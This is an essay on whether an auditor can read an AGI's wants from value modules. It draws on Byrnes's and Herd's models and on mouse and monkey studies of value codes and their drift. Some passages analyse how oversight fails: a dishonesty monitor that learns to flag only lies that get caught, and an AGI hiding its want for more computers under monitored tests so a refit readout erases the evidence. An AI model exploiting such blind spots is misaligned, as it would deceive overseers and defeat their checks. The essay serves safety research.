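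Herd replied that his own critic is very much in charge when he decides not to look for heroin. He thinks it supplies his strong preference against spending his life stealing to pay for the next dose. He accepted that habits are different, since the critic may act only after a habitual action is complete, or not at all. But the critic trained the actor, so he concluded that the critic is in charge "minus generalization errors", which are cases where the actor applies what it has learned to a new situation and does something the critic would not rate highly.

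That exception matters a great deal for an audit because an auditor is looking for wants that have spread beyond what the developers intended, and many of those would be generalization errors. A critic could predict an AGI's behaviour very well in familiar situations and still miss these errors.

The disagreement arises partly because the commenter is talking about reward and Herd about learned value. A similar example from Byrnes shows the difference. He knows cocaine would produce intense feelings, but he has never taken it, and the idea leaves him mostly unmoved. He thinks the brain's value predictors learn a lot from direct experience and very little from reading neuroscience papers. If so, an auditor who read his learned values would correctly find no want for cocaine, but she would have no warning of how quickly one dose could change that.

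Herd also argues that the critic is directly in charge whenever someone plans, because it scores each outcome the person foresees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman's critic gives +8 to the high from heroin, −6 to withdrawal and −9 to losing her job. The plan scores +8 if she thinks only about the high, but −7 if she thinks of all three outcomes. The critic's ratings stay the same, and the decision changes because she foresees more outcomes. Herd thinks the actor probably governs which predictions a person makes, and he describes the final decision as an interaction between actor, world-model and critic.

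The critic has good coverage of deliberate choices once the system has outcomes to consider, but it misses habits and the process that selects those outcomes. Herd estimates that the critic governs the vast majority of mammalian behaviour, but he gives no measurement. His estimate also counts habits that the critic trained long ago, which an auditor can't read from the critic now.

The critic may also assign value to things the AGI no longer wants or never wanted. The commenter compares the early rewards that evolution gave animals to a trail of breadcrumbs, which led them towards useful habits but did not matter in themselves. Developers might reward a young AGI for asking questions so that it learned to be helpful. If its critic kept giving questions high scores afterwards, an auditor could mistake a leftover from training for a lasting aim. Herd agrees that early rewards work this way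 but thinks that many rounds of learning turn them into something closer to adult values.

### Byrnes's Thought Assessors

Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains how Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives. It can react to pain or sugar, but it doesn't understand paintings, algebra or tax law, so it needs some other way to judge the learning subsystem's plans.

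One proposal is to read wants from Thought Assessors. By a "thought", Byrnes means everything the system currently has in mind, including what it sees, remembers and plans. Each assessor uses the activity that makes up the thought to predict one thing the steering subsystem can use, such as how likely a sweet taste is. When the taste arrives or fails to arrive, the steering subsystem supplies the correct answer, and the assessor adjusts its next prediction.

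Byrnes describes how this worked when he first ate prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. His brain linked the concept of eating the cake to sweetness and to positive value. The next time he considered ordering some, his assessors could predict sweetness, which could make his mouth water, and positive value, which could make the plan attractive.

The system gives credit to whatever thought is active when the result arrives, which can be the wrong thought. Suppose a man is thinking about a television show when someone punches him in the back. His brain has to attend to the punch before it learns anything, or he will start to dread the show. Byrnes thinks the brain usually gets this order right, though a slight false association may remain. An auditor might therefore find a small negative value attached to the show and waste time looking for a reason.

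The Thought Assessors turn complicated thoughts into a few simple predictions, so an outside observer can learn something about the thoughts by reading the predictions. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", meaning a poor imitation of real interpretability, which would let researchers look at any part of a learned system and understand what it does and why. The assessors predict only things that somebody chose beforehand, such as whether the current plan involves eating.

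This design seems to cover more than a critic used only during deliberate planning. In Byrnes's model, the system thinks a thought because that thought is more rewarding than the alternatives, so every step of thinking gets a score. This includes mental habits, but a reflex that bypassed thinking would not be scored.

A score may not contain much information about an abstract plan, though. One reader of Byrnes's series argues that a thought such as "I need to figure out how human social instincts work" probably has no meaning for the value function. The function may have learned only that goal-directed reasoning tends to get good results, and so allow the thought to continue. The reader believes that most of the powerful planning in clever people comes from this kind of reasoning. If an AGI worked that way, the value module would evaluate all its plans, but the scores would reveal little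 about what those plans were meant to achieve.

### Which drive makes a plan attractive

An AGI would probably have several innate drives, and Byrnes proposes a separate value function for each. He imagines drives such as curiosity, altruism, following social norms and doing what a human wants. The steering subsystem would combine the value functions' predictions using a formula written by the programmers, which might be as simple as a weighted average.

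The mathematics is straightforward when the total reward is a weighted sum. If each drive k produces a reward r_k and has a weight w_k, then

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Value is itself a discounted sum of future rewards, so it splits in the same way:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

Each V_k has to predict the reward for its own drive given what the AGI will actually do, which may differ from what would satisfy that drive best.

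Suppose an AGI plans to spend the night on a problem in algebra that its auditor cannot follow. With invented weights and predictions, she might see this:

| Drive | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Doing what the supervisor wants | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Following social norms | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.53 |

Curiosity accounts for about 85% of the plan's appeal. The auditor can learn this without understanding any algebra.

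Byrnes argues that the method would work even when a plan is many steps away from any basic reward. An AGI might like a way of thinking because it helps with brainstorming, which helps it prove theorems, which helps it debug code, and so on through ten more links. At each link, learning would pass back a separate value for each drive. If the chain ended in curiosity, the way of thinking at its start would also have a high curiosity value.

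The weights would also let an auditor test whether a drive affects the AGI's choices. If she reduced the weight on curiosity from 0.5 to 0.1, the plan's score would fall from 0.53 to 0.17, and the AGI should lose interest in the algebra at once. Nausea has a similar effect in people, making even the thought of cake unpleasant. Byrnes thinks the ability to change an AGI's motives so quickly would be an important safety feature, although he is not sure exactly how overseers should use it.

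He does not think adding up the scores would be safe, because a plan could do disastrously on every safety measure except one and still win with an enormous score on that one. He would prefer a formula with strongly diminishing returns, or minimum scores that every plan must reach. Either would make the readings harder to interpret, since a drive's contribution would then depend on the other scores. The auditor could still look at each prediction before the formula combined them.

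Separate value functions would help with the test of meaning, but they have the same limitation as PVLV's reward channels. The table shows that curiosity makes the plan appealing, but not what the AGI is curious about. It might be curious about algebra, or about whether solving this problem would get it access to a larger computer.

### One assessor for every word in the dictionary

Byrnes suggests finding out what a plan is about by adding assessors that monitor the AGI's thoughts without affecting its choices. He proposes 30,000 of them, one for each word in the dictionary. Each would estimate whether the current thought had something to do with its word. He hopes this might add only about 1% to the cost of running the AGI, but he says he doesn't know. Small assessors would also be less accurate. He thinks the brain's predictor of overall value is much more accurate than its predictor of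 salivation because it uses vastly more neurons.

Even accurate assessors would produce many false alarms. If each of 30,000 assessors fired wrongly on 1% of thoughts, about 300 would be wrong at any moment. The auditor could limit herself to a few important words, but she would have to know which words were important.

A list of words also leaves out how they relate to one another. If a plan activated DECEIVE, SUPERVISOR and REPORT, the AGI might be planning to deceive its supervisor in a report, or to report somebody else who was deceiving the supervisor. Byrnes expects that machine-learning specialists could improve on the dictionary with methods that use context. He also suggests using the human-labelled concepts in Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge.

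Some of the AGI's concepts may have no human word. In Byrnes's account, a system can want only what its world-model contains, because value has to attach to a concept. Someone who has never heard of football cannot yet like football, even if she would enjoy it. An AGI would invent new concepts and could want things that fall under them. A dictionary of human words would give the auditor only the nearest matches for these concepts.

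### When "dishonest" comes to mean "caught"

An assessor learns from the labels it gets, so wrong labels can change what it measures. Byrnes gives the example of honesty, where overseers who label an AGI's actions only afterward cannot separate saying something dishonest from getting caught doing so.

Suppose an AGI makes 1,000 statements in training and 100 of them are lies. The overseers catch 60 and label them dishonest. They label the other 940 statements honest, including 40 lies that they missed. Here is how two possible versions of the assessor would compare with the labels:

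| What the assessor detects | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| The AGI is lying | 960 out of 1,000 |
| The overseers will catch the AGI lying | 1,000 out of 1,000 |

Training would favour the second version because it fits the labels better. Testing the assessor on new statements wouldn't reveal the mistake if the same overseers labelled them, because they would miss the same sorts of lies. The auditor would have an assessor called "dishonesty" that appeared perfectly accurate but gave a score near zero when the AGI considered a lie that nobody could check.

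The auditor could improve the labels by staging situations where she already knows the truth. For example, she might give the AGI a document in a closed test and ask about its contents, so that she could recognise even a flawless lie. Those examples would count against the "caught" version, but they would cover only lies that somebody had thought to stage, so the assessor might still learn something narrower than dishonesty.

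Byrnes considers training the assessor on labelled videos instead. When Alice deceives Bob in a YouTube video, viewers can usually see the deception, so the AGI's ability to hide things does not affect the labels. But an assessor trained this way might respond to deception by anyone, not just by the AGI. If the assessor also helped to set the AGI's motives, the AGI might come to dislike other people's lies, which Byrnes thinks could be very dangerous, instead of avoiding its own. He calls this the first-person problem and does not know how to solve it.

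### Giving value to human flourishing

Byrnes describes his own plan for an AGI as mediocre. It is similar to Herd's button. He introduces it by imagining that the person you most admire tells you, at an impressionable moment, that the moon is wonderful. You might start gazing at it, collecting moon-themed cards and dreaming of a trip there. The concept of the moon has acquired a high value, and anything that involves the moon becomes more attractive.

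Developers would try to do the same with human flourishing. They would wait until the AGI had learned the concept from human language, find the activity that represents it, and give that activity a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero at first. The AGI could then work out that it needed to charge its batteries to promote human flourishing, and such useful steps would gradually gain some value of their own.

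To find the right activity, Byrnes suggests letting the AGI watch videos and recording what is active when someone says "human flourishing". He acknowledges that the developers might instead tag the concept of a person saying those words, or of a person saying them in a YouTube video. The edited AGI could then place enormous value on producing videos of people talking about flourishing.

The auditor would have trouble noticing the error if she tested the AGI with the same kind of video, because the score would be high for either concept. She could separate the two concepts by showing it a healthy, happy community in which nobody used the phrase, then an actor repeating the phrase in an empty room. Byrnes recommends further work of this general kind, including studying when the tagged neurons are active and what they connect to. That would take interpretability work, because neither the value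 module nor its score contains a label for the concept.

He picked flourishing partly because other targets seem even harder to find. To tag the concept "I am being helpful", developers would have to identify a moment when the AGI was sincerely helpful, and its behaviour alone could not prove its sincerity. Human flourishing at least appears in situations that the AGI can observe from outside.

Even a correctly tagged concept would be a loose bundle of associations. Byrnes doesn't know whether an AGI that valued human flourishing would stop people from turning into something not quite human, since the result might match its concept less well. He thinks the plan could plausibly lead to a future much better than the present, but he has no strong reason to believe it would.

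### Byrnes's warnings about interpretability

In January 2026 Byrnes revised his series on brain-like AGI. He explains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that he added a section because he had met a number of people who considered interpretability a silver bullet. He supports interpretability research but gives four reasons not to depend on it.

Some knowledge may be impossible to explain. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of small rules of thumb that nobody, including her, could easily describe, and an AGI's world-model might be full of similar knowledge.

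The number of entries is another obstacle. Byrnes asks how researchers will deal with millions of them if each one needs careful study. At a hypothetical rate of one entry a day, a team would need more than 2,700 years to study a million.

Byrnes also thinks that a brain-like AGI would need to keep learning as it ran, so there would be no fixed point at which training ended and use began. Researchers might have to keep pausing it to analyse it again, and a frozen assessor could lose track of concepts that had since changed. His last reason is that a company that kept pausing its AGI might lose to a less careful competitor that let its AGI run at full speed.

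Byrnes is writing here about the world-model, and a value module would avoid some of this work. An auditor could see that curiosity was driving a plan without decoding any of the entries behind it. But she would have to return to the world-model to learn what the AGI was curious about, or whether developers had tagged the concept of flourishing or only a phrase in a video. The value module narrows her search, and would save her a lot of work if it left a few dozen concepts to check instead of millions, but neither Herd nor Byrnes has shown that it would narrow the search that far.

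### Inner alignment

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes defines the alignment problem as making an AGI whose motivations are what its designers had in mind. An earlier version, *The alignment problem*, divides it into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the reward function gives rewards that agree with what the designers want. Inner alignment means that the AGI's value for an imagined plan accurately reflects the rewards the plan would trigger.

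In the honesty example, outer alignment fails if the overseers label only the lies they catch, because the training signal is then wrong. Inner alignment fails if every label is correct but the assessor still gives a low dishonesty score to some new kind of lie.

Byrnes asks whether we could trust the assessors in a very powerful AGI if they indicated that a plan almost certainly wouldn't violate human norms. He concludes that this is essentially the same as asking whether the AGI is inner aligned. An assessor predicts what the correct answer would turn out to be, so trusting it means trusting its prediction about a plan nobody has carried out. A powerful AGI would be useful partly because it came up with plans unlike anything in its training, but the assessors would have had the least training on such plans. The planner and the assessors may also work against each other, because training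 pushes them towards different targets.

This equivalence applies more to some readings than to others. An assessor for dishonesty is supposed to describe the plan, so an error makes the reading false. The overall value score also helps determine what the AGI does. A high score for a plan that will end badly is a poor forecast of reward, but the auditor can still correctly infer from it that the AGI is drawn to the plan. Byrnes's indifference to cocaine is accurate in the same way, since he does not want any, however large the reward would be.

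Perfect inner alignment, in which an AGI's values match future reward exactly, could be dangerous. The AGI's most attractive plan might then be to take control of its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes therefore wants reward to shape the AGI's values without the values ever matching it completely. An auditor could not judge such an AGI's wants just by checking how well its value module predicts reward.

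She might at least be able to tell when a reading is unreliable. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitoring program could detect when an AGI's concepts are breaking down in an unfamiliar situation. The signs might be that the assessors become uncertain or disagree in new ways, or that the prediction error swings between positive and negative as the AGI considers different aspects of a plan. The developers could reject any plan that set off the monitor, but the AGI might then do nothing, and they would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive until the AGI acted.

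## Value signals in the mouse brain, their spread and their stability

Herd and Byrnes both imagine an AGI that keeps its learned values in a known part, an arrangement they take from the brain. PVLV, for instance, puts a cue's learned value in the amygdala. But researchers recording from mice have found value signals in many other places, including parts of the cortex better known for smell or movement. If an AGI resembled a mouse in this respect, an auditor could read value in many places but couldn't assume that any one of them held all of it.

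### Six odours and eleven brain regions

In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) taught mice that some odours predict a reward. One odour always came before a reward, a second did so half the time, and a third never did. Each mouse learned two such sets, six odours in total. The mice had no choices to make, but they began licking before the reward was due, and they licked more when it was more likely.

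The second set of odours matters because a neuron that fires strongly for one rewarded odour may be responding only to the smell. If it responds in the same graded way to three more odours with the same reward probabilities, value is a better explanation.

Ottenheimer and colleagues recorded 5,332 neurons in five mice, using thin probes that pick up many cells at once. The probes covered 11 regions in the prefrontal, motor and olfactory cortex and the striatum. A mouse licks more when it expects more reward, so a neuron that helps to move the tongue can look like a value neuron. To separate the two effects, the researchers predicted each neuron's activity from the odours, licks and rewards together, then removed one of these at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. On this test, 24% of neurons carried information about odours, 11% about licks and 16% about both.

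They then tested what the odour neurons were tracking. In their value model, a neuron's response grows in proportion to the chance of reward, which was 0, 0.5 or 1. They compared this model with 152 alternatives, which assigned the same numbers to the wrong odours or had the neuron respond to only some odours. If all 153 models were equally likely to fit best, each would do so for about 0.7% of the odour neurons. The value model fit best for 14%, more than any other model.

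A further 35% of the odour neurons best fitted models that resembled the value model. Some of these neurons fired only for odours that guaranteed a reward. They would have looked like value neurons in an experiment with only one rewarded and one unrewarded odour. An auditor could make the same mistake with an AGI if she tested her readout on only one plan the system liked and one it didn't.

In a test close to an audit, the researchers also fitted a linear readout to the neurons' activity while leaving one odour out, then used it to estimate the missing odour's value. Estimates from the value neurons were better than those from other odour neurons. So a readout fitted to some cues can estimate the value of a new one, at least when the new cue is another smell and value is the probability of one kind of reward.

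Value neurons were found in every region at similar rates, with slightly more in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers could decode value about equally well from each region, even when they used only five value neurons at a time. Lick neurons and odour neurons were less evenly spread. Lick neurons were most common in a motor area that helps control licking, and odour neurons were most common in the olfactory cortex.

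Most of the value neurons tracked the odour's usual chance of reward. About 15% of them also varied with recent rewards, responding more strongly to the odour that was rewarded half the time when it had recently brought a reward. The mice's licking changed in the same way. These neurons probably reflect more closely what the animal expected on a given trial, which is what an auditor would want to know, but they were rare in every region recorded.

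The study does not test PVLV's claim about the amygdala, because its probes did not reach that area. They did reach the ventral striatum, where PVLV places expectations about the reward itself, and found value neurons much like those in the cortex. An auditor of a mouse could therefore learn about cue value without reading either of PVLV's main sites. But if she tried to change a value by editing one site, other sites might keep the old value.

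### How widely reward signals appear

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger survey that covers nearly the whole mouse brain. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration, recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories as they did the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct turns earned water, while wrong ones brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The recordings came from 279 brain areas, 201 of which had enough good data for the main analyses.

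Activity in nearly any region during the fifth of a second after the outcome was enough to tell whether the mouse had been right, and in many regions the decoding was almost perfect. Other information was harder to find. With other factors held constant, only 0.5% of neurons tracked which side the image was on, and 4% tracked the mouse's coming choice.

This signal reflects the arrival of reward, though, not learned value. Mice lick up the water they get as a reward, so the researchers could not separate the effect of licking from that of reward. During rewards, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues think movement probably accounts for more of the signal than reward does. They suggest repeating the recordings when the mouse is too full to want the water, so that it still licks but finds the water much less appealing.

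An auditor could make a similar mistake with an AGI. Suppose the system wrote a short thank-you message whenever its supervisors approved of its work. A probe trained to detect approval might score almost perfectly by detecting the message instead, and would then miss any approval that the system valued but did not acknowledge.

Other studies measured signals closer to learned value and also found them spread across the brain. Makino and Suhaimi (2025), in *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, imaged the upper surface of the mouse cortex and found neurons in several regions whose activity reflected reward prediction errors, which built up over longer periods in the higher-order regions. Value signals seem to be widespread in people too. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*,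 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains took part in an auction and reported how much they valued various snacks. Activity at many sites, in the cortex and below it, rose with the reported value.

The mouse experiments can't show that an auditor would get the same answer whichever of these regions they read. The task offered thirsty mice only one kind of reward, so the regions' value signals would agree whether they were copies of a single estimate or separate estimates that happened to match. Ottenheimer and colleagues suggest that the similar signals may hide differences in what each region tracks, such as motivation, arousal or uncertainty.

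### Whether these are value signals at all

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that animals and people may make many choices without working out what each option is worth. By value they mean an item's worth on a single scale that covers everything, on which an orange might be 3 and a car 5,000. This differs from a critic's V, which is a forecast of all future reward. An AGI with a critic would have a V because somebody had built it in, so their thesis would not rule out auditing it. But several of their arguments are relevant to reading value from neurons or from an artificial network.

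The first objection is that neurons can appear to track value by coincidence. Many experiments offer a monkey only three or so options. If a set of neurons responded to the identity of three juices, regardless of how good they were, each neuron's responses to the juices could fall in any of six orders from weakest to strongest. One order matches the monkey's preferences and another reverses them, so about a third of these neurons would seem to rise or fall with value. The mouse study is less open to this objection because it used six odours and compared many possible patterns.

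Hayden and Niv also point out that many supposed value signals depend on what else is available. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a preference between options than a fixed value for each one. A high reading in an audit might therefore mean only that the AGI disliked its other options. A plan to mislead a supervisor could score high next to being shut down and low next to telling the truth, and neither score would measure how much the system wanted to mislead anyone.

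Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons code value on a common scale, then two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as a different picture that signals 0.2 ml. If the neurons instead code the identity of the pictures, there is no reason to expect the responses to add up. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this. An auditor could similarly check whether an AGI's scores for separate benefits predict its score for a plan that combines them. Benefits can overlap, though, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

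They propose that, instead of learning values, brains often learn directly what to do. They illustrate this with an actor and critic facing four actions that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor may always choose the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights no longer show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is twice as good as the first. The critic doesn't hold this information either, because it has learned one value for the whole situation, not one for each action. To find out how much the system liked the options it turned down, an auditor would need a critic that scores individual plans, as in Herd's and Byrnes's proposals.

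Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which people's choices did not match the options' values. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then had to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair. They tended to pick the one from the losing pair, even though it could only lose and the other sometimes won. One explanation is that they had learned to choose that option and avoid the other, and these tendencies persisted when the comparison changed. An auditor who read accurate values from their brains would have predicted the opposite choice, which would be a failure of coverage.

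The main evidence on the other side comes from changing activity in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex and observing their choices. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis passed a small electric current through the region while monkeys chose between juices. The current raised the apparent value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction.

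The prediction depends on how these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one juice comes in amounts worth 0 to 10 and another in amounts worth 0 to 5, and that the neurons for each juice use 0 to 10 extra spikes a second to cover its range. Each extra spike a second then represents 1 unit of value for the first juice but half a unit for the second. A current that adds the same number of spikes to both groups should therefore shift choices towards the juice with the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues report that the shift was clearest at 50 microamps and disappeared at the highest currents, which disrupt neurons in more complicated ways.

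This is good evidence that the neurons' activity affects choice as a value signal would. It is hard to see why a signal for attention or arousal would bias choices according to the range of each juice. But the result doesn't show that the neurons encode value on a fixed scale. If they adjust to the range on offer, five spikes mean 5 units for one juice and 2.5 for the other, so an auditor would have to know the range to interpret a firing rate.

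Hunger and thirst provide another test, because a reward loses its appeal as an animal consumes more of it but keeps its identity. A neuron that tracked only identity should not change its response. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards, one of which lost its appeal faster than the other as the monkeys consumed them. The neurons' responses followed the drop in each reward's value. The review *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes similar older findings that neurons responded less to an odour once the animal had drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. These results count against a pure identity code, but a code for preferences would produce them too.

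They are also relevant to Byrnes's objection to PVLV that an animal may expect salt without wanting it. A readout from the orbitofrontal cortex would seem to reflect what the body needs, while a prediction of salt alone would not.

Even if the orbitofrontal signals are real, they may not guide every choice. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the region for simple choices whose values they have experienced directly. Researchers have also recorded from the region and silenced it in rats during a task that separates learning from choosing. The results suggest that its value signals inform learning elsewhere in the brain rather than directly driving choices. Ballesta and colleagues, who think the region does compare values, say their results don't rule out a contribution from other areas. Researchers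 on both sides of the dispute accept that value-related signals are widespread. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, which supports the orbitofrontal theory, says that neurons in many regions represent the values of goods.

The dispute matters less for an AGI whose designers give it a value module than for one that merely learns to behave as if it had values. In the second case, an auditor might fit a very accurate readout that measures only preferences among the options the system happened to face. Such a readout could be useful, but she shouldn't apply it to a new set of options.

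### Stability over a few days

A readout is useful only as long as it keeps its meaning. In a second experiment, Ottenheimer and colleagues recorded the same neurons on different days. They implanted a tiny lens in the prefrontal cortex of eight mice and used a microscope to watch neurons light up as they became active. They were able to find 371 neurons in all three sessions with the first set of odours.

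Much of the change happened in the first session. The number of neurons that carried information about odours more than doubled as the mice learned the task, whereas some neurons were related to licking from the start. An auditor who fitted her readout in the first few minutes would have fitted it to a code that was still changing.

After that the code was fairly stable. Each neuron's activity in one session resembled its activity in the next much more than chance would predict. Models fitted to the third session predicted activity in that session best, but their predictions beat shuffled data in all three. Most neurons that tracked odours in the third session had also tracked them earlier, and the same was true of neurons that tracked licking.

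Five of the mice also learned the second set of odours on separate days. On days five and six of training, when the mice had their third session with each set, the value model was the best fit across both sets for 9% of the odour neurons, and similar models were the best fit for another 47%. Many neurons therefore responded to value in much the same way from one day to the next, even with different odours.

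This is encouraging for an auditor who could refit her readout every week, but it is weaker evidence for a readout meant to last a year. The mice did one simple task with one kind of reward, and the experiment ended within days. The finding that neurons keep their preferences more than chance would predict also doesn't show that a fixed readout stays accurate.

The evidence on whether neural codes stay stable over longer periods is mixed. In representational drift, the neurons that carry a piece of information change over time although the animal behaves as before. Ottenheimer and colleagues cite compelling evidence of drift in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. The code for an odour there changes over weeks if the animal seldom encounters it. They also mention reports of drift in the prefrontal cortex, and several studies that found stable codes for learned cues there and in the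 orbitofrontal cortex.

The piriform result concerns smells, so it may not apply to value codes. If it did, the codes for rarely used wants would drift the most. An auditor who checked every day how an AGI valued obeying instructions would notice at once if that reading went wrong, but she might not notice that her readout no longer matched the code for a want that had not come up since training.

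A neuron's role can also change with the options on offer. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal remapping and circuit persistence in economic decisions*, found that individual orbitofrontal neurons adapt when a monkey has different goods to choose from, although their circuit persists. An auditor who knew the circuit might be able to follow this kind of change, but could lose track of it with only a list of weights for individual neurons.

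### What a turning code does to a fixed readout

We can use geometry to work out how much drift a readout can tolerate. The activity of a thousand units at one moment is a list of a thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. If the units encode value linearly, raising the value moves the point in a particular direction. The simplest readout measures how far the point has moved in that direction.

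If the direction turns by an angle θ and the signal stays as strong as before, the auditor's old readout picks up only the component along the old direction, which is cos θ times the signal's full strength.

To see what this does to an audit, take an AGI whose wanted plans produce a signal of +2 and whose unwanted plans produce −2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reading, and have the auditor treat anything above 0 as wanted. She would make these errors:

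| Angle turned | Share of the signal kept | Plans she misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 2% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 4% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 16% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 120° | −0.50 | 84% |

The first 30° of rotation reduce the readout's accuracy only slightly, so an auditor who checked it only in the early months might think it was more robust than it was. At 90° the readout is no better than guessing, and beyond that it has the wrong sign, so reversing it would be more accurate than trusting it.

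How soon she reached 60° would depend on the direction of the drift as well as its speed. If the code turned 10° a month, always the same way, it would take six months. If each month's 10° turn were at right angles to all the earlier ones, the readout would keep 98.5% of its remaining signal each month. It would still have 91% after six months and would take almost four years to fall to half. A space with a thousand dimensions has plenty of room for this second kind of drift. Learning that pushes the system steadily towards something new would be more like the first kind.

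Some drift is harmless because the changes in unit activity cancel out in the readout's weighted sum. Suppose an auditor reads value by averaging the activity of two units. In January the first unit's activity is 1.5 times the value and the second's is 0.5 times, so a plan worth 8 gives activities of 12 and 4, which average 8. By June the units have swapped roles and the same plan gives 4 and 12. The average is still 8, although the direction that codes value has turned by about 53°.

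The cosine rule doesn't apply to the average because the average lies midway between the old direction and the new one. If the auditor had matched her weights exactly to the January direction, she would have lost 40% of the signal after the same change. A readout that spreads its weight over many units may therefore last longer than one tuned closely to a single day's data, though it may also be less accurate on that day. This also means neuroscientists can't tell from changes in individual neurons whether a readout would fail, so they have to test the readout.

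The system may adapt to drift that makes the auditor's readings inaccurate. The parts of a brain that receive a value signal can keep learning as the signal changes, so the animal's behaviour can stay the same. The auditor's readout is outside the system and doesn't adjust unless she recalibrates it. Steady behaviour would therefore not be evidence that her readings were still accurate.

### Refitting and where the labels come from

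The obvious response to drift is to refit the readout, which requires new labels (known answers). In the mouse experiments, the researchers had these labels because they set how often each odour led to a reward, so they did not have to infer what the mouse wanted from its licking.

An auditor of an AGI would rarely have such labels, because she would be looking for wants that had grown beyond the rewards its developers gave. If she used the AGI's choices as labels instead, refitting would make her readout less independent of its behaviour.

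Suppose an AGI wants to acquire more computers, and the auditor's readout scores this want at 0.9 in January. By June the direction that encodes the want has rotated by 60°, so the score has fallen to 0.45, and the auditor decides to refit the readout. During monitored tests the AGI has turned down every chance to get more computers, because it has learned that its supervisors object, so she labels those opportunities 0. The new readout fits her labels well and scores the want close to 0. The refit has removed the remaining evidence of the want, which is as strong as ever.

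Hayden and Niv call a closely related difficulty in neuroscience "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". Suppose a researcher found neurons whose firing matched value perfectly. To show that they coded value and not just preference, she would need a case in which value and preference differed. But she measures value by observing preferences, so she has no independent measure to check the neurons against. Hayden and Niv conclude that it may be impossible, even in theory, to measure value in the brain independently of behaviour.

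The auditor could try to avoid relying on behaviour by reusing her old readings. She would show the AGI the January plans again in June and train the new readout to reproduce their January scores. This would correct for drift if the AGI's wants had stayed the same, but if they had changed, it would hide the change. Finding such changes is one of the main reasons to repeat an audit.

She might do better to refit only on outcomes whose appeal she could establish in some other way. If the designers had built in a drive to recharge a low battery, for example, she could be fairly confident that the AGI valued a charger more when its battery was nearly empty. Such examples would show how far the code for charging had turned, but they would help with other wants only if the whole code had turned together. The piriform evidence suggests that rarely used parts might move more.

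An explicit critic would save the auditor some of this work, because the auditor could read its output directly instead of fitting a readout. But the critic's inputs come from the world-model, and what they represent can change while the critic stays the same.

### The frozen assessor

Byrnes considers training an AGI's Thought Assessors on labelled videos and then freezing them before the AGI starts work on real problems. Freezing would stop later experience from corrupting the assessors. But the AGI would keep learning, so its concepts would keep changing while the assessors' connections to them stayed fixed.

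Byrnes worries about a frozen assessor for human flourishing that also determines what the AGI wants. As the world-model changes, the assessor might end up pointing at something random, and the AGI would then pursue that instead. He gives this as one of several examples of what could go wrong and says it is hard to know what would happen.

If drift turns the code for flourishing by 60°, the frozen assessor keeps half of its response to flourishing. It also responds to a direction unrelated to flourishing, with about 0.87 (the sine of 60°) of its original sensitivity. If the AGI had come to use that direction for another concept, such as people saying that they are happy, an equally strong signal for that concept would raise the score more than flourishing would.

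If an assessor only monitors the AGI's thoughts, like those for dictionary words, such drift would mislead the auditor without changing what the AGI wants. If the assessor sets motives, drift would change what the AGI wants, and a high score would no longer mean that the plan had much to do with flourishing.

Byrnes suggests that the AGI might have to return to labelled videos from time to time so that its assessors could keep up. People would then have to keep supplying labels as the world and the AGI's understanding of it changed. He sees no obvious correct answer to what human flourishing would mean in a future where people had merged with computers, so the labellers might eventually not know which labels to give.

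## Goals held in prefrontal cortex rather than in value units

An auditor who reads value learns how good a system estimates a cue or a plan to be, but she may still not know what the system is trying to do. Suppose the woman who buys coffee every morning walks past the café on her way to the dentist. The café's sign has the same learned value as on any other day, but it has almost no bearing on where she is going. The commenter who gave the heroin example would probably look for the woman's current goal in the actor. Some of the people who built PVLV look for it in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, where they think the brain holds an active goal.

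### How a simulated rat chooses a drink

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy, Herd and colleagues (2014) argue that most behaviour starts from a goal rather than a stimulus. They define a goal as a representation, spread over several brain areas, that links an outcome the animal cares about with cues about progress and a plan for reaching it. Hunger alone is not a goal, because a hungry animal may be busy with something else.

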